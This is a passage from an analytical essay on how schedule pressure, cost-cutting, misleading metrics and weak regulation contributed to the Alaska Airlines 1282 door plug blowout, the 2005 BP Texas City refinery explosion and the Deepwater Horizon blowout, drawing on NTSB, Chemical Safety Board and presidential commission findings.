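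In its report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, traced the failure to Boeing's plant at Renton. The supplier Spirit AeroSystems had built the fuselage and secured the plug with four bolts. The fuselage reached Renton on 31 August 2023, and the next day Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Spirit's workers had to replace the rivets, which required opening the plug, and only Boeing's workers were allowed to open it.

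On 6 September a Spirit contractor recorded replacing the rivets, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. Spirit later said the contractor had confused two aircraft. Staff passed the problem up to more senior managers while the aircraft continued down the production line. By 17 September the aircraft had reached the last of ten positions, still with the faulty rivets.

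Opening the plug meant taking out its bolts, so Boeing's rules required a removal record, which lists the steps for putting everything back and requires an inspector to check the result. On 17 September, someone noted in the factory's tracking system that this record had to be created before the plug was opened, but by the next morning somebody had opened the plug without one. Spirit's workers repaired the rivets, and on 19 September somebody closed the plug without its bolts. At about 6:39 that evening, Boeing employees discussing the interior by text message shared a photograph of the closed plug. It shows three of the four bolt locations, all empty.

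Workers then covered the area with insulation and a wall panel. The inspector who signed off the job on 20 September told investigators that signing off involved checking that the earlier steps had signatures, not looking at the aircraft. Alaska Airlines took delivery soon afterwards. The plug moved upward by fractions of an inch over many flights until it came free. According to a Boeing engineering review, either of the two lower bolts alone would have held it in place.

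Boeing staff were also supposed to finish checking the fuselage wall before anyone covered it with insulation, but they installed the insulation on 1 September, with the rivet problem still unresolved. They misapplied the stamp that marks a job as partly done. If they had used it correctly, someone would have had to inspect the area again after the repair, and the NTSB thought that person might have noticed the empty holes.

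Investigators never found out who opened or closed the plug. Boeing had 24 door workers at Renton, and the one who usually opened plugs was on leave both the day this one was opened and the day it was closed. No door worker was on duty when somebody closed it.

### A rule that people kept breaking

Boeing's instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long and listed more cases where no record was needed than cases where one was. Boeing had revised them 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023 they came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA, and Boeing had reported nine of them itself. In July 2023, two months before the door plug left the factory without its bolts, Boeing reminded all employees to document removals.

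Boeing's records show 62 times since 2018 when staff opened or removed a door plug and completed the right paperwork. The process could evidently work when someone who knew it did the job. But a search of the records can't find the times when staff did this work without recording it.

The FAA had accepted all of Boeing's attempts to fix the problem. Its inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton in the year to September 2023, none of which cited the removal instructions. Their system for planning audits didn't reliably identify recurring problems, and the agency usually destroyed enforcement records after five years. The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause of the accident, and the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing factor. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, asked where the FAA had been and called it the "absolute last barrier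 of defense", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*.

The skipping of removal records at Boeing resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, except that NASA had formally accepted the O-ring damage, while Boeing's managers and regulators agreed that skipping a record was wrong. They kept sending reminders and rewriting the instructions, and treated each case as closed.

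### Inexperienced workers and a faster line

The crashes contributed to the shortage of experienced workers. Before 2018, Boeing was building 737s at a rate of about 52 a month. It cut production after the crashes, stopped hiring and didn't replace people who left. The pandemic then reduced output to fewer than ten a month, and many long-serving employees retired. When Boeing tried to return to its old production rate in 2022, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme told investigators that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 or 30% in a decade.

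New door workers learned by watching colleagues, with no list of tasks to master and no record of what they had practised. Boeing never formally assessed the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce. Before raising production, it reviewed whether the factory was ready, but the NTSB found that these reviews considered things like the supply of parts and workers rather than hazards that could lead to an accident.

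The evidence doesn't establish that schedule pressure caused the missing bolts. Several production workers mentioned pressure, though most didn't consider it excessive, and none said anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. The NTSB planned a wider survey for October 2024, but a seven-week strike began shortly before it. Investigators eventually cancelled the survey because the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. They concluded that they could not assess whether there had been harmful pressure on the line.

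They did establish that the aircraft kept moving with a repair outstanding and that workers fitted seats and wall panels around the unfinished area. A schedule can make a mistake more likely in this way even if no manager tells anyone to hurry. Ed Pierson's 2018 warning about the same plant fits the door plug blowout better than it fits the two crashes.

### Managers and workers on safety

In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes published its review of Boeing's safety management, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation, and many found the safety procedures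 confusing because they kept changing. FLYING's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* reports that employees were also sceptical that Boeing's new safety system would last.

The panel also examined the unit of Boeing employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised the unit since its 2016 survey, giving managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But the panel warned that retaliation was still possible through decisions on pay and whom to lay off first.

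The panel had done most of its work before the door plug accident, and much of it concerned design and certification, so its findings aren't direct evidence about the Renton line. But the NTSB found something similar there. None of the 15 production staff and contractors it asked could explain what a safety management system was, and most associated "safety culture" with personal safety. Boeing had agreed to set up such a system in its 2015 settlement with the FAA, but eight years later it still hadn't fully extended the system to the 737 line.

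In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Boeing was responsible for 44 of them.

### A prosecution without a conviction

In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. The alleged breach did not concern the missing bolts. Boeing disputed the finding, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, objecting to a diversity provision for choosing the monitor and to the small role the deal gave the court.

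Prosecutors then stopped seeking a guilty plea. Under a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025, Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead of answering to a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said the agreement did too little to hold Boeing accountable, but that he couldn't block it merely because he disagreed with it.

| Purpose | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
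| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | none |
| Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality work | none specified | $455 million |

The two penalties together come to less than 3% of what the crashes had cost Boeing by January 2020. The $455 million isn't really a punishment, since Boeing spends it on its own operations. For a firm weighing the cost of safety against the cost of neglecting it, the prosecution mattered much less than the grounding of the MAX.

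### Limiting production

After the door plug accident, the FAA stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production beyond 38 a month. Airlines pay most of the price of an aircraft when they receive it, so limiting production also limits Boeing's revenue. Unlike a fine, the cap costs Boeing more the longer the problems last, and the FAA can impose it without winning a court case.

If Moody's earlier estimate of Boeing's profit on each MAX still held, building 47 a month instead of 38 would be worth $108 million to $135 million a month. About two months at the lower rate would therefore cost Boeing as much as one of its criminal penalties. The cap probably limited output for only part of the time it was in force. Boeing's own problems held production down for much of the period before June 2025, when its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company was "very close" to 38 a month. Still, the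 cap prevented Boeing from planning a quick return to its old rate.

The FAA raised the limit in October 2025 after inspecting the production lines, and Boeing raised production to 42 aircraft a month. In May 2026, after another FAA review, Boeing began moving to 47 (CAPA, *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*, 2026). Ortberg expected the line to settle at that rate within a few months. He was more cautious about the next step, to 52, which would return Boeing to its pre-crash rate.

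Boeing and the FAA also agreed on six measures of the factory's health, including workers' proficiency, shortages of parts and hours spent on rework. These are proxy measures, and they can miss work that nobody records. The rivet repair would have added to the rework hours, but the missing bolts would not have shown up because nobody recorded removing them. If good figures help Boeing win permission to build more aircraft, managers also have a reason to leave rework unrecorded.

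### Restored trust or fading attention

Each new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, alternating with FAA inspectors. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA restored Boeing's full authority on 20 July 2026, after comparing the two sets of inspections over eight months and finding similar results.

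That is better evidence than a promise from Boeing, and the FAA returned the authority in stages. But the comparison covers only what inspectors can find at the end of production. The FAA was already issuing the MAX's certificates in 2023, and this did not prevent the Alaska accident. Its own inspectors would have approved the aircraft with the empty bolt holes hidden behind a wall panel. The FAA says its inspectors will now concentrate on finding risks earlier in production, which would be a better use of their time if they do it.

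Boeing has also made changes that address what went wrong at Renton. Aircraft can no longer move to the next position with key jobs unfinished unless staff assess the risk and plan for it. New door workers must perform each task ten times under supervision, and only people with extra training can start a removal record. Homendy said Ortberg had made many safety improvements but Boeing needed to do more (OPB, 2025).

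Other evidence suggests that the FAA gave Boeing back its authority too soon. In 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general found weaknesses in the agency's audits similar to those the NTSB later described. The FAA's own deadlines for fixing them ran as late as March 2028, well after it returned Boeing's authority. On 23 November 2026 the German aviation news report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* described a new review by the inspector general. It will cover the FAA's supervision of Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, including a recently revised method for assessing risk.

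The FAA's review of the 737 MAX 10 shows that the agency is still willing to examine a problem when Boeing badly wants an approval. Boeing needs the model to turn its record backlog of orders into cash. In September 2026, with certification apparently days away, the FAA announced a safety review of a software fault that can add to pilots' workload after a missed landing approach. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing faces potential 737 Max 10 delay as FAA reviews software issue* that the fault had emerged nearly two years earlier. The FAA had nevertheless certified the MAX 7 in August with the same software. The FAA and Boeing held their final certification meeting on the MAX 10 on 16 October, and the formal signatures could follow within a week, according to Ostrower's *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* (2026).

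On balance, the evidence suggests that Boeing has improved how it builds aircraft, but there is much less evidence on whether the improvement will survive faster production. Boeing planned to open a fourth 737 line, at Everett, in the summer of 2026. Staffing it while the existing lines speed up could again leave new workers doing unfamiliar jobs without an experienced colleague nearby, as happened at Renton in 2023.

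## BP's Texas City refinery: budget cuts and a misleading safety measure

The measures that Boeing and the FAA chose for the Renton factory at least concern how well workers build aircraft. Managers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, relied on the injury rate, which had little to do with the refinery's greatest danger. The rate had been a third of the industry average before an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180.

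The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose fines. Its investigators conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, including many of BP's audits and emails.

### A tower filled to the top

After a month of maintenance, BP was restarting part of a unit that makes ingredients for high-octane petrol. The equipment included a 170-foot tower that heats hydrocarbons to separate the lighter ones from the heavier ones. Liquid normally collects only in the bottom few feet of the tower, where the level gauge covered a 5-foot span.

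The night crew filled the tower past the top of the gauge, as crews often did. One alarm sounded, but a second, independent alarm failed. The next morning the control-room operator believed he had been told not to send liquid to storage, so he left the outlet valve closed when he started pumping more in. Liquid flowed in for about three hours while almost none came out.

The gauge misled him because it worked by buoyancy. Once liquid had covered it completely, its reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as a furnace heated the tower. At 1:04 p.m. the gauge showed 7.9 feet and falling, while the real level was 158 feet. Operators could not check the level by eye because the tower's sight glass had been too dirty to use for years. The control system also showed flow into and out of the unit on separate screens.

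Ten minutes later, liquid spilled over the top and down a pipe to three safety valves, which opened for six minutes. They discharged into a drum with a tall vent stack, a 1950s design. The stack was open to the air, whereas a modern system would have caught the liquid and burned the vapour in a flare. Fuel shot out of the stack, fell to the ground and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

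All 15 people killed were contractors in or near temporary office trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum. They were there to work on a different unit, and BP had put the trailers there for convenience. BP's rules called for a hazard analysis of any trailer within 350 feet of a process unit, but nobody on the team reviewing the first trailer had been trained to do one. The team attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. BP then added nine more trailers without any review.

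### No time for the checks

BP's own investigators stressed the crew's mistakes. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), the company's final report named staff's failure to follow procedures as one of the critical factors. The crew did break the written procedure, which required them to keep the gauge at 50% and let liquid flow out to storage.

But crews had been violating the procedure for years. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid level had risen above the gauge's range. Operators kept the level high because, if it dropped too far, the furnace could lose its flow and shut down, ending the startup. None of those startups caused an explosion, just as earlier shuttle flights had survived O-ring damage, and managers did not update the procedure or examine the records that showed the high levels.

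Under schedule pressure, supervisors and managers bypassed several safeguards. Workers had reported the faulty gauge, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair it before the restart. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because the unit was starting up, then initialled the form to show that the checks were complete. Managers also skipped a formal safety review that would have required them to clear non-essential people from the area.

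The control-room operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He was running three units, a job that BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift under normal conditions. The one supervisor on duty who knew the unit left that morning for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. Telling operators to follow the procedure would not have changed their schedules, workload or supervision.

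### Two rounds of 25%

Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP at the start of 1999, had already been cutting costs there. Between 1992 and 1999, the refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41%. After the merger, BP's chief executive told the business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001.

The head of one BP refinery thought the cost-cutting target was unsafe after so many years of cuts and refused to meet it in full. Texas City came close to the target in a single year, reducing its fixed cash costs by 23%. Its managers cut inspection and maintenance staff, training courses and fire drills. They also reduced capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by 45%.

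BP cut control-room staffing and the training budget. It merged two control-room jobs into one and later added a third unit to that job. Between 1998 and 2004, the training department for BP's sites in the area lost half its budget and went from 28 staff to eight. The department had pressed for simulators on which operators could practise startups and emergencies, but managers objected to the cost. After the explosion, the head of training wrote that the accident would cost enough to buy several simulators for every unit.

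Cost was also one reason the refinery kept the old vent. Amoco's standards called for replacing such vents during major modifications, but in 1997 it replaced this drum and stack with similar equipment. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make the pipe large enough to serve this unit too. The refinery manager, who was under financial pressure and unsure what future regulations would require, said no and told them to "bank the savings", which came to $150,000.

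The explosion cost BP more than $1.5 billion, or 10,000 times the difference in cost between the pipe sizes. That ratio somewhat overstates the financial case for a flare, because connecting the unit to one would have cost more than that difference. Still, BP could have spent a great deal on a proper flare and saved money overall.

The refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, its best year ever. Late that year, BP's refining executives still asked it to cut its 2005 budget by another 25%. The refinery's head argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored.

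Total maintenance spending at Texas City rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, which partly result from neglecting maintenance earlier. An industry benchmark then showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than its peers, and managers set a goal of closing the gap by cutting maintenance 25%. The benchmark compared costs without measuring process safety, so the cost of years of neglect looked like inefficiency.

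### Years of warnings

BP's managers received repeated warnings. A 2002 study raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident", citing more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years. A follow-up that year linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance. In 2003 auditors complained of a "checkbook mentality", in which staff spent whatever was in the budget rather than what the risks required.

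In March 2004 a pipe burst and caused a $30 million fire. Workers had found that the pipe was thinning during a shutdown but restarted the unit without repairing it. BP's investigators reported "intimidation to meet schedule and budget". Three workers died in two other accidents that year. In November, managers showed supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work".

The refinery's head then asked consultants to survey the staff, and 1,080 people responded. The consultants reported in January 2005 that they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. A business plan dated 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

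People at Texas City put their fears in writing and presented them to executives, whereas Boeing's engineers did not share what they knew about a pilot's slow reaction. But some of the remedies at Texas City did not address the problem. Managers responded to the deaths of 2004 mainly with campaigns to make workers obey safety rules. They spent repair money mostly on docks, tanks and utilities, although the fire had started in a process unit.

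### Why the injury rate looked so good

BP tracked the number of recordable injuries, those serious enough that employers must log them, per 100 full-time workers per year. In 2003 and 2004, this rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan. It determined 10% of the bonus, while cost determined 50%.

The injury rate reveals little about the risk of an explosion. Suppose two refineries each employ 1,800 people, and an explosion at either would kill 15 and injure 180. Refinery A has more falls and cuts but maintains its pipes and gauges. Refinery B has excellent handrails and fewer falls, but it neglects its equipment. In a year without an explosion, Refinery B would have the lower injury rate, even though an explosion is more likely there.

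| | Refinery A | Refinery B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary injuries per year | 27 | 9 |
| Injury rate in a year without an explosion | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Annual chance of an explosion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Average deaths per year from explosions | 0.015 | 0.3 |

Refinery B has a third of Refinery A's injury rate but 20 times its risk of an explosion. B has an 82% chance of going ten years without an explosion, and during those years its managers would earn larger safety bonuses than A's. B would still look safer if deaths and injuries from explosions were averaged in, because BP's injury rate counted a death the same as any other injury. B's long-run average would be about 0.7, less than half of A's.

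Other numbers at Texas City did show the decline. Leaks and other escapes of material from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, far more than chance would explain. BP recorded these figures but did not use them to manage the refinery. Staff also closed 95% of safety tasks arising from audits and accident investigations on time in 2002, but only 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager said the rate had dropped since 2003, when BP stopped counting it towards bonuses. Other things changed too, but the drop is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when an employer stops paying for one task and keeps paying for others.

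BP's refining executives considered intervening further at Texas City after the deaths in 2004, but held back because injury rates had improved. On 17 March 2005 the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", and that an executive had raised their bonus scores.

This measure also misled the regulator. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates, even though it had recognised after a 1989 chemical plant explosion that this would miss rare disasters. Between 1995 and the Texas City explosion, federal OSHA carried out no planned, comprehensive process safety inspections at any oil refinery. In the 20 years before the explosion, at least ten people died at Texas City, and OSHA collected $77,860 in fines there. After the explosion, it found more than 300 wilful violations and fined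 BP $21 million. OSHA had few inspectors trained for this work, which can explain its failure without regulatory capture.

### Did BP withhold the money on purpose?

At the Board's urging, BP appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found serious process safety problems at every one, which makes it hard to blame the problems at Texas City only on BP having inherited a bad plant. Like the Board, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of good process safety, though it noted that other companies did the same.

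The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure from BP's executives had "impaired process safety performance at Texas City". The Baker panel found that BP had not always provided enough resources for safety, but said it did not have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld them to save money.

These findings are compatible because the Board examined the effects of the cuts, while the panel commented on BP's intentions. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame or look for the causes of the explosion, so its statement does not clear BP of deliberately withholding money.

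The Board's evidence supports both trade and drift. Executives knew the refinery was in poor condition and still asked for cuts, so they were trading away some margin of safety. But they seem to have taken the falling injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe, and its hazard reviews had dismissed an overfilled tower as not credible. The consultants found that it was easier for managers to put off repairs because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". Texas City had nine plant managers in about a decade. If the annual risk of an explosion was 1 in 50, a manager who stayed for a year would have had a 98% chance of leaving before one happened.

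### Counting leaks instead of falls

In 2007 the Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union develop a standard set of process safety indicators. API published Recommended Practice 754 in April 2010, the month of BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster. The standard, written for refineries and chemical plants, sorts indicators into four tiers:

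- Tier 1: releases of material with serious consequences, such as a death, an evacuation or a large fire
- Tier 2: smaller releases
- Tier 3: near misses, such as a process going beyond its safe limits
- Tier 4: whether staff complete inspections, training and other safety work on time

Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly and use Tiers 3 and 4 mainly within their own plants.

These counts measure the hazard much more directly than injury counts do, but there is little evidence that they predict large accidents. Leaks did rise before the explosion at Texas City, but that is only one case. The United States had about 144 refineries in 2007. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster every year, the industry would average one every seven years, so researchers would need decades of data to tell whether refineries with more leaks were more likely to explode.

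A plant can miss warnings even with the right kind of indicator. Tier 3 should capture repeated overfilling of a tower, but only if the company has set a maximum liquid level. BP had a programme for recording when equipment went outside its safe limits, but had never set an upper limit for the liquid in this tower. The business plan of March 2005 also listed among the main risks that staff were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". Tying bonuses to the number of reported leaks could discourage reporting further.

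## Deepwater Horizon: a well behind schedule and a regulator that collected royalties

In April 2010, BP was trying to finish an oil well called Macondo, about 50 miles off the coast of Louisiana. On the evening of 20 April, oil and gas rushed up the well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the floating rig drilling it. Eleven men died. The rig sank two days later, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico over 87 days.

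BP owned most of the well and designed it, but contractors did most of the work. Transocean owned the rig and supplied its crew, and Halliburton designed and pumped the cement. Only seven of the 126 people on board worked for BP.

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate the accident. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* presents the commission's findings, and the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) gives a longer account by its lawyers. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana heard two months of evidence in 2013. His *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) sets out his ruling on who was at fault. The investigators and the judge agree on much of what happened but differ on what motivated it.

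### A million dollars a day

By 9 April BP was $60 million over budget and 54 days behind schedule, according to the court. The chief counsel gives lower figures: BP had spent more than $142 million against a planned $96 million and was at least 38 days late. The court's $60 million is close to the extra $58 million that BP had asked its partners to authorise, which may explain the difference in the budget figures.

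The rig cost BP $533,495 a day to rent, or about $1 million a day with fuel and services. At that rate, 54 lost days would cost about $54 million, which could account for most of the overrun. Other wells were waiting for the rig, including Kaskida, where BP had to start drilling by 16 May or risk losing the lease.

Some workers on Macondo called it the "well from hell". Drillers hold back oil and gas by filling a well with a heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, oil or gas flows into the well, which drillers call a kick, and if it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away. The range of safe mud weights at Macondo was narrow and shrank as the well got deeper. In March a kick left the drill pipe stuck, and the crew had to drill around it. A BP geologist blamed a "'we can get away with this' attitude" among the drilling team.

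In early April the rock cracked and drilling mud leaked out of the well into the cracks. The crew spent days sealing them. BP then drilled another 100 feet with little or no safety margin, to get through the whole reservoir and measure it. Barbier accepted an expert's view that this was dangerous and found that BP had done it for profit. The decision to keep drilling was not a result of schedule pressure, since stopping at once would have been quicker. BP then abandoned the last 1,840 feet of the planned well, and the deeper oil it had hoped to find there, because drilling further would have been unsafe.

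### How to seal a well and test the seal

As a well gets deeper, the crew lines it with steel pipe called casing. To seal the gap between the pipe and the rock, they pump cement down the inside of the pipe and push it along with drilling mud. The cement flows out of the bottom of the pipe and rises into the gap, where it sets. Valves near the bottom of the pipe should stop the cement from flowing back. All of this happens miles below the rig, where nobody can see it, so the crew has to use pressures and volumes to work out where the cement went.

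BP planned to seal the well and have a cheaper rig prepare it for production later, because the Deepwater Horizon was too expensive to keep on site. Before the rig could leave, its crew had to replace the mud in the top 8,367 feet with seawater. Fluid pressure in pounds per square inch (psi) is roughly 0.052 times the density in pounds per gallon times the depth in feet. The mud weighed about 14.0 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs about 8.6, so the change would lower the pressure at the bottom by 0.052 × 5.4 × 8,367, or about 2,350 psi. The fluid left in the well would then be too light to hold back the reservoir, so the cement would have to do it.

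A negative pressure test checks whether the cement in a well will hold once the drilling mud is removed. The crew temporarily lowers the pressure in the well to what it will be without the mud. They open a pipe at the rig until its pressure reaches zero, then close it and watch. If the cement holds, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows out. If the pressure climbs, something is leaking into the well. This was the only test at Macondo that checked the cement at the bottom of the well, and federal rules did not require it.

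### Nine decisions that raised the risk

The National Commission listed nine decisions that made a blowout more likely. It judged that a less risky option existed for each, and that seven of the decisions saved time. The column below on safer options draws on the Commission's discussion.

| Decision | Safer option | Did it save time? | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use only six centralizers | Wait for more of the preferred type | Yes | BP onshore |
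| Pump the cement without final test results | Wait, or redesign the cement | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps BP, onshore |
| Skip the cement log | Run it | Yes | BP onshore |
| Use leftover materials to separate mud from seawater | Use a fluid tested for that purpose | Yes | BP onshore |
| Remove the mud above the well before setting a second cement plug | Set the plug first | Unclear | BP onshore |
| Put that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Put it higher up | Unclear | BP onshore, with the regulator's approval |
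| Install no other barriers | Add a mechanical plug | Yes | BP onshore |
| Stop testing after odd pressure readings | Find out what caused them | Yes | BP, perhaps Transocean, on the rig |
| Bypass the mud tanks and do other jobs during the final mud removal | Keep measuring the flow | Yes | Transocean, perhaps BP, on the rig |

The table can't show how often BP put speed first, because the Commission listed only decisions that raised the risk. BP also made slow and cautious choices, such as spending days repairing the rock and stopping drilling early.

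The table omits one of the most disputed decisions, the choice of the last length of casing. BP could run a "long string" in one piece from the seabed to the bottom of the well, or hang a shorter "liner" from the casing above. The liner would have been easier to cement but might have been more likely to leak over the life of the well. Halliburton's computer model suggested that the long string could not be cemented reliably, so BP's engineers switched to a liner. They switched back after a BP expert corrected some of the model's inputs. Several parties in the lawsuit argued that BP mainly wanted to cut costs. Barbier found that BP had debated the options thoroughly, that cost was only one factor and that the choice did not cause the blowout. The National Commission thought the long string had made it harder to get a good cement job, but could not tell whether it contributed directly to the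 blowout.

Centralizers hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP's original design called for at least 16, but its supplier had only six of the preferred type. When Halliburton's model showed that six were too few, BP managers had 15 more flown to the rig. John Guide, who was in charge of operations at the well, objected that they would take ten hours to install and had loose parts that could catch on the way down. The ten hours would have cost about $400,000. BP used only six centralizers. Another engineer, who saw a case for using more, wrote "who cares, it's done, end of story". He added that he would rather have to repair the cement than get the casing stuck, so he was considering risk as well as time. The Commission could not establish whether more centralizers would have prevented the blowout.

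Halliburton's cement contained nitrogen bubbles, which made it lighter and so less likely to crack the rock. Such cement becomes porous if the bubbles merge before it sets. Two tests in February and one in April indicated that the mixture was unstable. Halliburton sent BP the result of one February test without pointing out the problem, and there is no evidence that anyone at BP examined it. Halliburton began another 48-hour test at about 2 a.m. on 18 April, after preparing the sample for twice as long. It finished pumping the cement 80 minutes before that test was due to end. Waiting for the result would have delayed the job by less than a day, though a bad result would have meant a longer delay.

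BP had a second reason to doubt the seal. The crew had needed nine attempts and 3,142 psi to free the valves at the bottom of the casing, when about 600 psi should have been enough. Mud then circulated at a much lower pressure than expected, and the crew decided that the gauge was broken. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concluded that the evidence available at the time indicated the valves had probably failed to seal. Barbier found that the valves had never closed and that the attempt to free them had broken the casing near the bottom, so the cement went to the wrong place. In his view, the cement was unstable, but this did not cause the blowout.

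A team from the oil services company Schlumberger was on the rig to run a cement log, which uses sound to show how well the cement has bonded. BP had decided beforehand to run the log mainly if the well lost fluid during cementing. It lost none, so BP sent the team home on the morning of 20 April. The engineers had worried about losing fluid for days, and they took the lack of any loss as proof that the cementing had worked, although cement can end up in the wrong place even when no fluid is lost. The log could not have checked the lowest part of the casing, where the oil got in, but it might have shown a problem higher up.

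BP changed the plan for the final steps at least three times in the last eight days. Its supervisors on the rig first saw the final version at 10:43 on the morning of the blowout. The plan had the crew remove the mud before setting the second plug, leaving the cement at the bottom as the only physical barrier inside the well while they worked. BP wanted the plug set deep because it planned to hang 3,000 feet of pipe below a locking device at the top of the well, to press the device into place. BP's specialist for that device had recommended about 1,300 feet. BP had chosen the Deepwater Horizon to fit the device because it could do so faster than the next rig, and that choice helped produce a riskier plan for the whole well.

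BP did have a strong review process, in which outside teams examined a well's design before drilling began. But once drilling was under way and each extra day cost BP $1 million, the Macondo team could change procedures such as these without any formal analysis of the risk. The chief counsel found that nearly every decision that might have contributed to the blowout was made during this stage.

### Three hours on 20 April

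The crew began the negative pressure test at 5 p.m. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to 266 psi, but it jumped to 1,262 psi when they closed the pipe. After tightening a leaking seal, they lowered the pressure to zero, but it climbed back to at least 773 psi. They tried a third time, and it rose to 1,400 psi. The National Commission concluded that only a leak into the well could have caused the last reading.

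Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor, reportedly explained the pressure on the drill pipe as a "bladder effect", caused by heavy mud above a rubber seal pressing on the fluid below. Every witness who later discussed this with investigators said no such effect exists. Donald Vidrine, one of BP's two supervisors on duty, asked for another test on a different pipe, the kill line. Nothing flowed from the kill line for 30 minutes, but the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. The two pipes should have shown the same pressure. At 8 p.m. they declared the test a success.

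The spacer, a fluid that crews pump between mud and seawater to keep them apart, may have clogged the kill line. BP had told its mud contractor to make it from two thick materials left over on the rig. BP would have had to treat these as hazardous waste if it had shipped them to shore, but the crew could legally dump them in the sea once they had been through the well. Nobody on the rig had used the mixture as a spacer before, and nobody had fully tested it for that purpose. If it did clog the line, a choice made to avoid a disposal problem produced the reading from which the crew concluded that the well was safe.

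BP's engineers on shore had not stressed to the men doing the test how difficult the cement job had been. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test or had formally trained people to interpret it. Two BP managers visiting the rig that evening were engineers, but the supervisors didn't ask them about the readings.

Transocean knew that a well could pass this test and still leak. In December 2009, gas entered one of its North Sea wells after a successful test, and the crew closed the well just in time. The company warned its North Sea crews that "tested barriers can fail". It also posted an advisory online that the Deepwater Horizon's crew could have seen, but there is no sign that any of them did.

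At 8:02 p.m. the crew began removing the rest of the mud. Pressure readings showed signs of trouble from 9:01, but the crew did not recognise that oil and gas were entering the well until mud was spewing onto the rig floor about 40 minutes later. The first explosion came at 9:49. By then gas had passed the blowout preventer, a stack of giant valves on the seabed, so even a perfect preventer could not have saved the 11 men who died. The court found that one of the preventer's automatic systems would have sealed the well afterwards, preventing most of the spill, if it had been properly maintained.

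### What drove the decisions

The National Commission could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it cost less. Its chief counsel, however, considered it "a reasonable inference" that the overruns had affected decisions, consciously or not, given how many of those decisions saved time and raised the risk. He relied mainly on company documents and voluntary interviews, in which almost every witness denied feeling extra pressure to hurry. The Commission had no power to subpoena evidence, and Halliburton refused to hand over its management documents.

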